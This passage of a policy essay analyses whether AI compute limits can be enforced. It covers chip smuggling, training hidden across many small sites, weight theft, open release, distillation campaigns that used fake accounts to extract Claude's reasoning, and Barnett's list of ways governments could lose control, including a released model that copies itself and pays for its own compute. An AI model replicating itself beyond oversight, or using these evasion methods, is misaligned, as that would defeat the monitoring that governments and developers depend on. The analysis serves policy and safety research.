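For part of 2026, China could buy some of these chips legally. In 2025 the US government had allowed Nvidia to sell China a version of its Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that these licensed sales came to $2.4 billion in the third quarter. At $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. On 17 November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China, and it included no such sales in its forecast.

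Smuggling may have supplied more. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A single developer with all of these chips could carry out between three and 31 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time, but the chips are probably spread among many buyers. The estimate spans a tenfold range because outsiders know little about the smuggling.

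Official actions in November suggest that the problem persists, but they don't show how large it is. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted to know who at Nvidia knew about possible breaches of the export rules, according to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). Nvidia's board had already taken direct charge of compliance.

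A Chinese company can also rent chips that never enter China. On 19 November the United States brought in a rule aimed at this practice (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply significant amounts of compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Sellers and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

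The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipment. The rule also affects chips that Chinese firms design and have made elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that factories must presume an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls under the controls, and that they now have fewer ways to show it doesn't.

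The rule closes an obvious gap, but it depends on companies correctly identifying their customers, who can hide behind a series of subsidiaries. It also doesn't affect chips that smugglers have already delivered. Chinese experts quoted by Global Times, a state-run newspaper, expect American pressure to speed up the move to Chinese chips. China's government has an interest in making that argument, but it is plausible, because a company that can't rely on foreign supplies has more reason to buy at home.

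Export controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind the frontier. Moonshot, for example, trails it by about three months. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, and a shortage of chips also limits how many users a developer can serve and how many experiments it can run. But delaying a competitor by a few months does much less to prevent a dangerous system than stopping the competitor would.

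### Training spread over many sites

A developer who wanted to avoid notice could put 16 H100s in each of several ordinary buildings and connect the sites over the internet. Each site would use about 11 kilowatts, far too little to stand out in satellite images or electricity records.

The number of sites needed depends heavily on the compute limit. At the rate used in the first table, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 20 such sites to finish in 90 days, or only five to finish in a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 2,000 sites for 90 days. Even if working at a distance halved the chips' efficiency, a small group could manage the 40 sites then needed for the smaller 90-day run. It could hardly buy the 64,000 chips and operate the 4,000 sites needed for the larger one without attracting attention. Distributed training is therefore a serious threat to the draft treaty's limit but a much smaller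 threat to a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Splitting up a cluster would not make it legal, because the draft treats chips that work together on a task as one cluster, however slow the connection. The draft also tries to make splitting difficult by limiting the memory at an unmonitored site to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so such a site could hold a model with about 80 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Larger models would have to be divided between sites, which would then need to exchange data much more often.

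Slow connections between sites are the other obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of an 80-billion-parameter model takes up 160 gigabytes. Sending it takes over 20 minutes at one gigabit a second and about 50 seconds at 25 gigabits a second, the speed above which the draft automatically counts separate machines as one cluster. Such delays would make training impractical if the sites had to compare results every few seconds, as chips in a data centre do. If each site could train alone for several hours between exchanges, a 20-minute delay would hardly matter. How well a model learns with such infrequent exchanges depends on the training method, and better methods would make hidden training easier.

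The draft would therefore ban research into decentralised training, and in 2026 Scher still listed such research as something that could endanger verification. A ban could slow the discovery of new methods, but people would still know the ones already published.

### Checking for forbidden research

The draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Without these restrictions, developers could keep improving their models within the compute limit. The technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

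Small experiments are almost impossible to detect. A 2025 study cited by Scher found that researchers had developed about half of the new techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster the treaty would cover, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

Testing an idea properly takes more compute than a small experiment, because many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important advances show their full benefit only at scale. A secret group would therefore be tempted to do its early work on hidden chips and then move to a large, monitored cluster, where inspectors could catch it by checking the training code for unfamiliar methods. This check is one of the most useful of the 28 verification measures that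 Scher lists, because it doesn't require anyone to find the original experiment. It fails if the group has a large enough secret data centre of its own.

Other measures focus on people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Governments could also pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It has given whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, since most people obey the law and investors would leave. He calls this figure speculative. It is also of little use for predicting what would happen to a secret government programme, whose staff would have official permission and protection.

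Companies that declared their work would face closer supervision. Resident auditors could watch what they do, and an AI system could review all their code and report possible violations without showing trade secrets to foreign inspectors. The system would have to be competent and hard to fool, and inspectors would need proof that the company had submitted all its code. Scher considers automated review one of the best options for declared organisations, but it doesn't help with undeclared ones.

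Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and AI that can do research makes them more dangerous. As long as progress depends on human experts, a secret project has to recruit them, and any of them might reveal it. Once AI systems can do the work, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the data centre could also be smaller.

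Scher and colleagues assumed in their draft that existing models could not yet do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that if this changed, governments would have to monitor inference too, which would be far more intrusive. By mid-2026, Scher expected that AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Inspectors would then have to check what models were working on in every data centre, and still find small, undeclared clusters.

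## Can finished models be kept from spreading?

A secret group that obtained a finished model wouldn't need to train one. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each, about the combined memory of 35 H100s. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $1 million. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 32,000 chips, roughly 900 times as many.

A copy on 35 chips could serve only a small number of users at once, but an attacker doesn't need many. MIRI's draft treaty would hinder an attacker slightly by limiting the memory at an unmonitored site to 1,280 gigabytes. That is too little for Kimi K3, even compressed to half a byte per parameter, but enough for a model with two trillion parameters compressed to the same degree.

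A limit on training keeps the number of actors small only if finished models stay with their developers. Someone might steal the weights, the developer might publish them, or a rival might use distillation to copy some of the model's abilities.

### Theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, identifies 38 ways someone might steal model weights and defines five levels of security against theft.

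| Security level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and disloyal staff |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Even level 5 offers no guarantee. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

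Developers don't publish the security level they have reached (*Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI), so the evidence for 2026 is indirect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which defines similar levels for protecting research ideas, suggests that most frontier developers may already use the measures in the lower levels. The level 5 standard has 43 controls and a target date of 2028 or 2029, partly because secure buildings, hardware and staff take years to plan. Leading developers can probably keep out ordinary criminals, but none has shown publicly that it could stop a determined state.

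Security measures also have to let a company keep working. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the difficulty of reaching level 5 while staying productive and competitive. A developer could lock its weights in a vault with no network connection, but then it couldn't serve customers or run experiments.

The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat. Copying 2,800 gigabytes takes about six hours at one gigabit a second. If a data centre capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take 26 days, giving defenders much more time to notice. Such a cap is practical if the traffic is mostly text, which takes up little space.

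Research ideas are harder to guard than model weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. As RAND notes, an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. But someone who steals a training method still needs the chips to train a model with it, a step they could skip by stealing the weights.

### Open release

A developer has most of its control over an open-weight model before it publishes the weights. Until then, it can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test the model, or keep the weights private. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, so it could still have withheld them for eleven days after the announcement.

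Once others have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall the copies or see how people use them. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. It can sue a company that breaks the licence, but the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a terrorist. Sharma argues that Chinese developers give models away in order to sell the services around them. Selling services may give them influence over paying customers, but no control over anyone who only wants the weights.

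The model's safeguards may not last either. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few minutes of further training can remove them (cited in Gomes, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, argue that better technical safeguards, new standards and a better-prepared society could make open release safer. Until safeguards can survive deliberate attempts to remove them, a developer has to assume that some users will have the model without any.

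Inspectors also have no way to verify that a model no longer exists. They can watch a company destroy a disk, but they can't know whether someone has kept another copy. An encrypted copy looks like random data, and one hidden copy is enough to make more. Nuclear inspectors can account for uranium because a missing kilogram leaves a gap in the records, but copying a model leaves the original in place. A treaty could order its members to delete a dangerous model, but it would have to rely on trust, informants and control of the chips needed to run the model.

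Secure hardware might eventually help contain models whose unencrypted weights have never left it. Gomes proposes tying the most capable models to approved machines that prevent cloning. If the weights had only left those machines in encrypted form, destroying the key would make every outside copy useless. This is a long way off for large models. An experimental system Gomes describes can move a protected program between machines in 0.7 seconds, but that figure is for programs with up to 16 kilobytes of data, and Kimi K3 is about 175 million times larger. Most secure computing of this kind also runs on ordinary processors, which are much slower for AI.

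### Where the law can still reach

An export licence lets a government decide who may receive a model's weights. This suits unpublished weights, because an identifiable company holds them and would have to send them to someone, but it makes little sense for published weights, which anyone abroad can download. American export law therefore generally exempts technology that its owner has made public without restricting further distribution. In January 2025 the US government introduced controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but they applied only to closed models, as an article in Just Security explained. The government withdrew the rule that May and tried a different approach in 2026 with models that Anthropic hosted.

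Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most obvious time to apply them is before publication, while the developer has the only copy. Afterwards, governments can restrict the sale of chips, which limits how many copies someone can run. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favours acting through the companies that provide access to models. A cloud company can monitor its customers and turn some away, even if the model they want to run is public.

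Liability gives companies another reason to be careful. Gomes describes a revised European directive under which a business that sells a product containing an open-weight model may have to pay for harm caused by defects, even if it wasn't at fault. The directive exempts free software shared outside commercial activity. Neither liability nor cloud monitoring does much to stop someone from running a compressed model at home.

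In the United States, a rule requiring a licence to publish weights might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way.

American law is also limited because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for more open-source AI but also for security and "controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that China hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. If China stopped releases, it could slow the spread of advanced weights more than any American rule on publication could.

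### Distillation

Distillation copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, so others can gain those abilities even if the original's weights are perfectly secure. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million of these to MiniMax, and said that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

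By September Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. The table uses Anthropic's figures as given in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) and adds a daily average because the figures cover different periods.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
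| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Some of the increase may come from better detection. *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June. The September figure for May to July is five times as high. Either Alibaba sped up sharply in July or Anthropic found accounts it had missed.

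The US government supported the accusations. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their AI development. They alleged, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

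China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US acted on them. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right about the technique, but this argument doesn't address the allegation about fake accounts.

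The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. At least some of these details must be wrong, because R1 came out in January 2025, while OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek may still have distilled some models.

The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a rival's model improved. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes an experiment by Anthropic in which a model trained on the full reasoning that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote before answering scored 80.4 per cent on a programming test, while a model trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective, but training on summaries may still improve a rival's model a good deal. We can't tell how much without the same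 model's score before any distillation.

To protect this reasoning, Anthropic now prevents new developer accounts from editing Claude's record of a conversation, which stops them from making repeated attempts to draw the reasoning out. Automated filters block suspicious requests, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged customers even for most blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI reported an even larger improvement in its internal tests, where attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

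A 90 per cent cut, the low end of Anthropic's range, would leave Alibaba with about 15 million exchanges over three months, nearly as many as all three companies had together in the February report. A 99 per cent cut, the high end, would leave 1.5 million. Distillers can also change their methods, or buy records of other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying these records as harder to stop.

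These defences cost money and inconvenience honest users. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away, and that its filters block fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand. The security agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, but an honest researcher mistaken for a distiller can't correct for hidden changes. Anthropic dropped a similar policy after researchers objected.

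One careful company can't stop distillation alone, because distillers can switch to a model with weaker protection. American export controls also didn't cover unauthorised distillation as of June, Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. If a distilled model's developer publishes its weights, anyone can get the same abilities without sending requests to the original company. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It has a commercial interest in making that case, but the concern is reasonable, since a distiller can copy the abilities it wants without copying the refusals.

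### Whether closing open models would hide the problem

Gomes argues that banning open-weight models without offering an alternative would move risky activity out of sight, because some people would use unofficial copies and others would turn to providers that Western regulators can't supervise. Countries without enough chips to train their own models would depend more on foreign cloud companies. Gomes compares weights to encryption software, which the United States tried and failed to keep from spreading in the 1990s because people could easily copy the code.

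In June 2026, the day after the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two best models, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model any business could download and run anywhere. An article in Lawfare presents this as the market's response to the restriction. Z.ai must have trained the model before the restriction, so the episode shows that users had an alternative, but not that the restriction created it.

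Gomes's other evidence is less direct. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. American authorities also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Both cases show that people evade restrictions, but they don't measure how much dangerous use a ban on open weights would prevent or how much would remain.

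The argument about visibility is also weak, because a ban could only hide people who now use open models through a cloud company that keeps records. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer is already out of sight. Gomes acknowledges that local tools let users avoid such monitoring, and that access limits can reduce real risks when a model's abilities are extreme. He would keep weights widely available and rely on checks built into chips, which aren't ready yet.

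Supporters of restriction reply that nobody can undo a release. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay that generally favours openness, accepts this as the strongest argument for blocking a release. It still supports blocking one only with extraordinary evidence, and only if rules on products and uses couldn't prevent a serious danger in time. But convincing evidence of harm may not appear until people have the weights.

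The permanence of a public release matters most for the first model at a given level of ability, because once that model is out, blocking a similar one prevents little extra harm. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so a government that wants to keep an ability private has to act early and persuade other governments to do the same.

### What a restriction would cost

Open-weight models give customers an alternative to the few companies that sell access to closed ones. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* explains that this matters even to the military, because no competitor can adjust or maintain a system if its supplier keeps the weights secret. The US Army has had the same concern about aircraft, and once rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because it didn't meet the Army's requirements for open technical data.

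Organisations can also run an open model on their own computers, which keeps confidential records in-house. For many countries, this may be the only practical way to adapt an advanced model to local needs. Gomes cites a 2024 study finding that only 30 countries had public cloud centres with AI chips. Smaller open models can run on ordinary servers. Rio de Janeiro's city government has built its own model from one of Alibaba's.

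Withholding the weights would also harm research. Independent scientists who have the weights can examine how a model works internally, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments without asking the developer's permission. CSIS also expects outside inspection to help find security flaws. A company that offers access only through its own website can stop experiments it dislikes or change the model halfway through a study.

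A restriction could still allow some of this work. Governments could require developers to let approved researchers study closed weights inside secure buildings, or exempt models below a certain level of ability. A milder option, suggested in a Tech Policy Press article, is to reject a ban but hold open-weight developers to the same duty to reduce risks as other developers. Developers would then have to test their models before release, but the duty would achieve little unless a regulator could stop a release after a bad result.

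## How long could a limit last as AI gets cheaper to build?

Even a government that found every large data centre and kept all model weights secret would have to keep revising its limit, because developers learn to produce the same ability with less compute. An ability that takes 32,000 chips to produce this year may take a few thousand next year, and eventually few enough to fit in an ordinary office. How long a limit could last depends on how fast the compute requirement falls, and on whether the limit applies to the newest systems or to one ability.

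### Two opposite trends

The most advanced AI system costs more to build each year. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is roughly 3,000 times as high. But once someone has built a system, matching it gets cheaper. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) gives three reasons: hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads.

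Better algorithms can save much computing time. Older language models processed a passage one word at a time, which left most of the chips in a big cluster idle. The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, processes all the words of a training passage at once, which keeps the chips in use. Anyone who learns of such an improvement can use it without paying for the failed experiments behind it.

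In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Toner uses these two trends to argue against indefinite restrictions. She accepts most of the usual case for restrictions, which is that AI may soon make it much easier to hack infrastructure or engineer a disease, that some people would try, and that a single success could kill millions. But she doesn't think governments could keep such abilities away from attackers for long.

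A limit on only the most advanced AI systems is easier to maintain as they become more expensive to build, because few actors can afford them. Falling costs weaken a limit on systems above a fixed level of capability, since more actors can reach that level. A terrorist who wants to attack a power grid needs only a system good enough for the job, even if better ones exist. Toner therefore considers chip export controls useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand.

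Toner compares the falling cost of building AI to a steady drop in the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology hasn't developed like that, but Toner says AI often goes from needing a world-class cluster to running on a gaming chip within a couple of years. A permanent restriction would therefore become more invasive and less effective over time.

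One reply is that only the frontier matters, because defenders with the newest AI can beat attackers with older models. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. For example, a newer model might design a vaccine against a virus that an older one helped engineer, but someone would still have to manufacture and distribute the vaccine.

### What a temporary limit can buy

Toner would instead use the adaptation buffer, the period before a dangerous ability becomes widely available, to prepare society for it. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting the ability earlier or by delaying its spread, which she supports for limited periods. If testers foresee a dangerous ability six months before any model has it, and open-weight models match it six months after the first model does, defenders have a year to prepare. When Toner wrote, OpenAI had reported that its models were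 close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, so she concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

The delay before dangerous capabilities spread may be too short for defenders to prepare. Open-weight models were only months behind the leading models in cyber capabilities in 2026, and maintainers were known to have fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software.

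A short delay could do more harm than good. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares controlled access, which slows down both adversaries and defenders, with a broad release that reaches everyone at once. Its model multiplies the harm from adversaries under controlled access by λ/(λ+ρ), where λ is the rate at which they acquire the withheld ability and ρ is the rate at which future harm is discounted. With ρ at 10 per cent a year, controlled access halves the harm if adversaries need ten years on average to acquire the ability. If they need four months, it removes only about 3 per cent, while defenders without access still have to wait. Under certain conditions, broad release is the better policy once adversaries' speed exceeds a threshold.

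The formula probably undervalues a head start. It comes from a simplified version of the model in which attackers' harm and defenders' protection add up, so defenders gain nothing extra by finishing before the attackers arrive. Toner's argument depends on that extra gain. For example, a hospital that repairs its computers a week before an attack is much better off than one that repairs them a week after.

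Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will be enough. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she doubts society would cope. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Utilities might also be too hard to protect in time.

Toner's argument covers misuse by people, not takeover by AI. Societies have long adapted to dangerous tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. Toner suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation are really worried about takeover and talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. When she questions them, she often finds that they want a delay of only a year or two, which is close to her own position.

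### How quickly the chips add up to less

At the rates used earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 32,000 H100s for 90 days. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, training an equally capable model in the same time takes about 1,200 chips after three years. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it takes about 32. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of this yearly gain ranging from 3 to 60 times.

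| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 32,000 | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 10 times | 32,000 | 3,200 | 320 | 32 |
| 60 times | 32,000 | 530 | 9 | Less than 1 |

At $30,000 each, 1,200 chips would cost $36 million and 32 would cost about $1 million. Inspectors would struggle to find a cluster of fewer than 100 chips. At the slowest rate, the run would fit into a cluster that small after a little over five years, and would drop below 16 chips, where the draft treaty starts to apply, after about seven years. At the middle rate, it would reach these two points after two and a half years and about three years and four months. At the fastest rate, it would reach them after less than a year and a half and just under two years.

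The last entry in the table shows that these rates are unreliable over long periods. It implies that one H100 could do in two weeks what now takes 32,000 of them three months, although a large model wouldn't fit in that chip's memory. Barnett notes that if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model, limits on compute would probably become infeasible.

To keep a particular ability out of reach, regulators would have to lower a compute threshold as fast as efficiency improved. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 10²³ FLOP within three years. Dozens of models had already used more than that by 2024, so the lowered threshold would cover work that many organisations can do and that would often be harmless.

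### Why the estimates differ so much

The gap between efficiency gains of 3 and 60 times a year widens quickly because the gains compound. Over three years, training would become 27 times as efficient at the lowest estimate and 216,000 times as efficient at the highest. Barnett doesn't reconcile the studies behind this range, but some of the gap could come from researchers defining "the same ability" differently.

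Researchers can measure AI progress by pretraining loss, which is how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, or by test scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning. A study that used pretraining loss would find almost no progress between the two models, despite the large improvement in test scores.

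The estimates also depend on whose compute researchers count. Suppose one company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later a newcomer matches its scores with 10²⁵ FLOP after training on the first model's answers. If using those answers cut the newcomer's compute by a factor of three, better methods account for only a factor of about 3.3 in the tenfold reduction. The choice of models matters too, because some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

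The higher estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper to build are often the relevant ones for a limit on newcomers, because newcomers can use every available shortcut, including distillation. An agreement that blocked distillation and kept new methods secret would bring the rate closer to the lower estimates. Scher suggests protecting AI developers' existing algorithms and data in addition to controlling chips. Barnett expects restraining AI for more than a few months would probably also require some restrictions on research.

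### When enforcement becomes too expensive

Cheaper AI threatens a limit only if someone wants to build it. In Sytsma's framework, each actor compares what an ability is worth to it with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the ability worth acquiring, so a government has to stop more of them to maintain its limit. Its controls can fail without any change in policy if enforcement demands more than it can sustain.

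In an invented example, an ability costs $1 billion to acquire, and ten actors think it is worth that much. Each time the cost falls by a factor of three, the number of actors who think the ability is worth the cost triples. The government allows ten actors to have it and spends $1 million a year policing each of the others, from an annual budget of $500 million. If the cost falls by a factor of three each year, the government can police everyone for about three years and seven months. The table shows how long the budget would be enough under other policies.

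| Policy | Years until policing exceeds the budget |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.6 |
| Double the cost of acquiring the ability | 4.2 |
| Halve the cost of policing each actor | 4.2 |
| Keep the cost of policing 100 actors at $100 million, but make it rise only tenfold when their number rises a hundredfold | 5.0 |

Export controls belong in the second row because they deter actors who were only just willing to pay. That gains about seven and a half months here, or less than four if the cost of the ability falls tenfold a year. The last row shows the kind of enforcement that Sytsma recommends, whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Checks at a few chip factories would be an example, since each factory serves many buyers and inspectors don't have to visit every buyer.

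In Sytsma's framework, failure requires several conditions to hold at once, and policy can change most of them. But Sytsma expects controls on AI to delay the spread of an ability, not to contain it permanently. Governments should use the delay to protect the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the models have spread. This approach is promising for biological weapons, which require laboratory materials, but less so for hacking, which may require little more than a computer and the model.

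Agreements between countries face a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a country that secretly breaks a deal and risks detection within a certain window. The chance of detection is 1−e^(−mw), where m is the intensity of monitoring and w is the length of the window. If successful cheating is worth ten times as much as keeping the deal, with both measured against having no deal, then cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is at least 90 per cent.

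If more efficient training lets a secret project finish sooner, there is less time to detect it. If that time fell from twelve months to three, monitoring would have to be four times as intensive to keep the same 90 per cent chance of detection. Monitoring also has drawbacks, including the loss of military and commercial secrets, and a country will accept it only while the agreement leaves it better off than a race would. An agreement can therefore become impossible to sustain even if neither country has changed its mind about the danger.

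### Fifteen ways to lose control

Falling costs are only one of the developments that could rule out a limit. Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. The table groups them by his four categories.

| Category | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
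| Control of hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Evasion of chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or longer use of compute by finished models | Training across many sites; failed restrictions on research | None |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people | None | None |
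| Politics | None | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

A government that expects a ban might stockpile chips in advance, or refuse to let inspectors count those in its military data centres. New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. A simpler way of making chips could change that, but Barnett considers this speculative. If inspectors stopped trusting their monitoring equipment, they could order the chips switched off and then check that the owners had complied. This would be expensive, but governments could reverse it.

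Barnett rates two of the threats to training limits as almost impossible to reverse. One is better algorithms, since people can't unlearn a published method. The other covers entirely new kinds of AI, which might need far less compute, and inference scaling, in which a finished model becomes more capable by working on a problem for longer. A limit on training doesn't restrict inference scaling, but the extra computation may still require a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching.

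Training spread across many sites is difficult but possible to counter. Governments could restrict the size or memory of unmonitored clusters and ask internet providers to look for the data traffic that such training produces, although a skilled group might disguise that traffic. Restrictions on research could fail if scientists moved to countries that didn't cooperate, or if AI systems could do the research themselves.

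All three pathways in the third category are almost impossible to reverse. Ordinary training spreads copies of a model across many chips and saves earlier versions, which makes it even harder to prove that a developer has deleted them all. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor inference, including on small clusters if the model could run on them. A released model that could copy itself and pay for its own computers would be harder still to stop. Barnett cites a RAND study that considered shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and even those measures might fail.

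The political pathways matter here mainly because they delay an agreement while the technical problems grow. An agreement gets harder to reach if society comes to depend on AI or more countries become able to build it. War between the United States and China could stop negotiations altogether and give both countries a reason to build AI faster.

A reversible problem can lead to an irreversible one. Barnett judges that eight of the other 14 pathways could lead directly to someone training a dangerous model. A government can tighten its inspections after discovering that a developer evaded them, for example, but it can't undo the training run.

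Barnett also argues that nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. He therefore wants governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing better monitoring. He expects these steps to cost relatively little, and they would leave developers free to continue for now.

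His ratings are one researcher's judgements, and MIRI already favours a halt. The distinction between reversible and irreversible steps is still useful to people who disagree with MIRI, since it shows which decisions a government can safely postpone. He would discourage chip sales to small buyers and offer those buyers access through cloud companies instead. This would make chips easier to track, but it would also give the few companies that own the data centres more power over everyone else, a drawback he says little about.

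### The faster progress of 2026

Recent data from OpenAI suggest that progress at the frontier has sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's internal measurements of pretraining loss, which developers usually keep secret. It gives the loss as log-perplexity, which measures how badly, on average, a model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen. At a log-perplexity of 0.7, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

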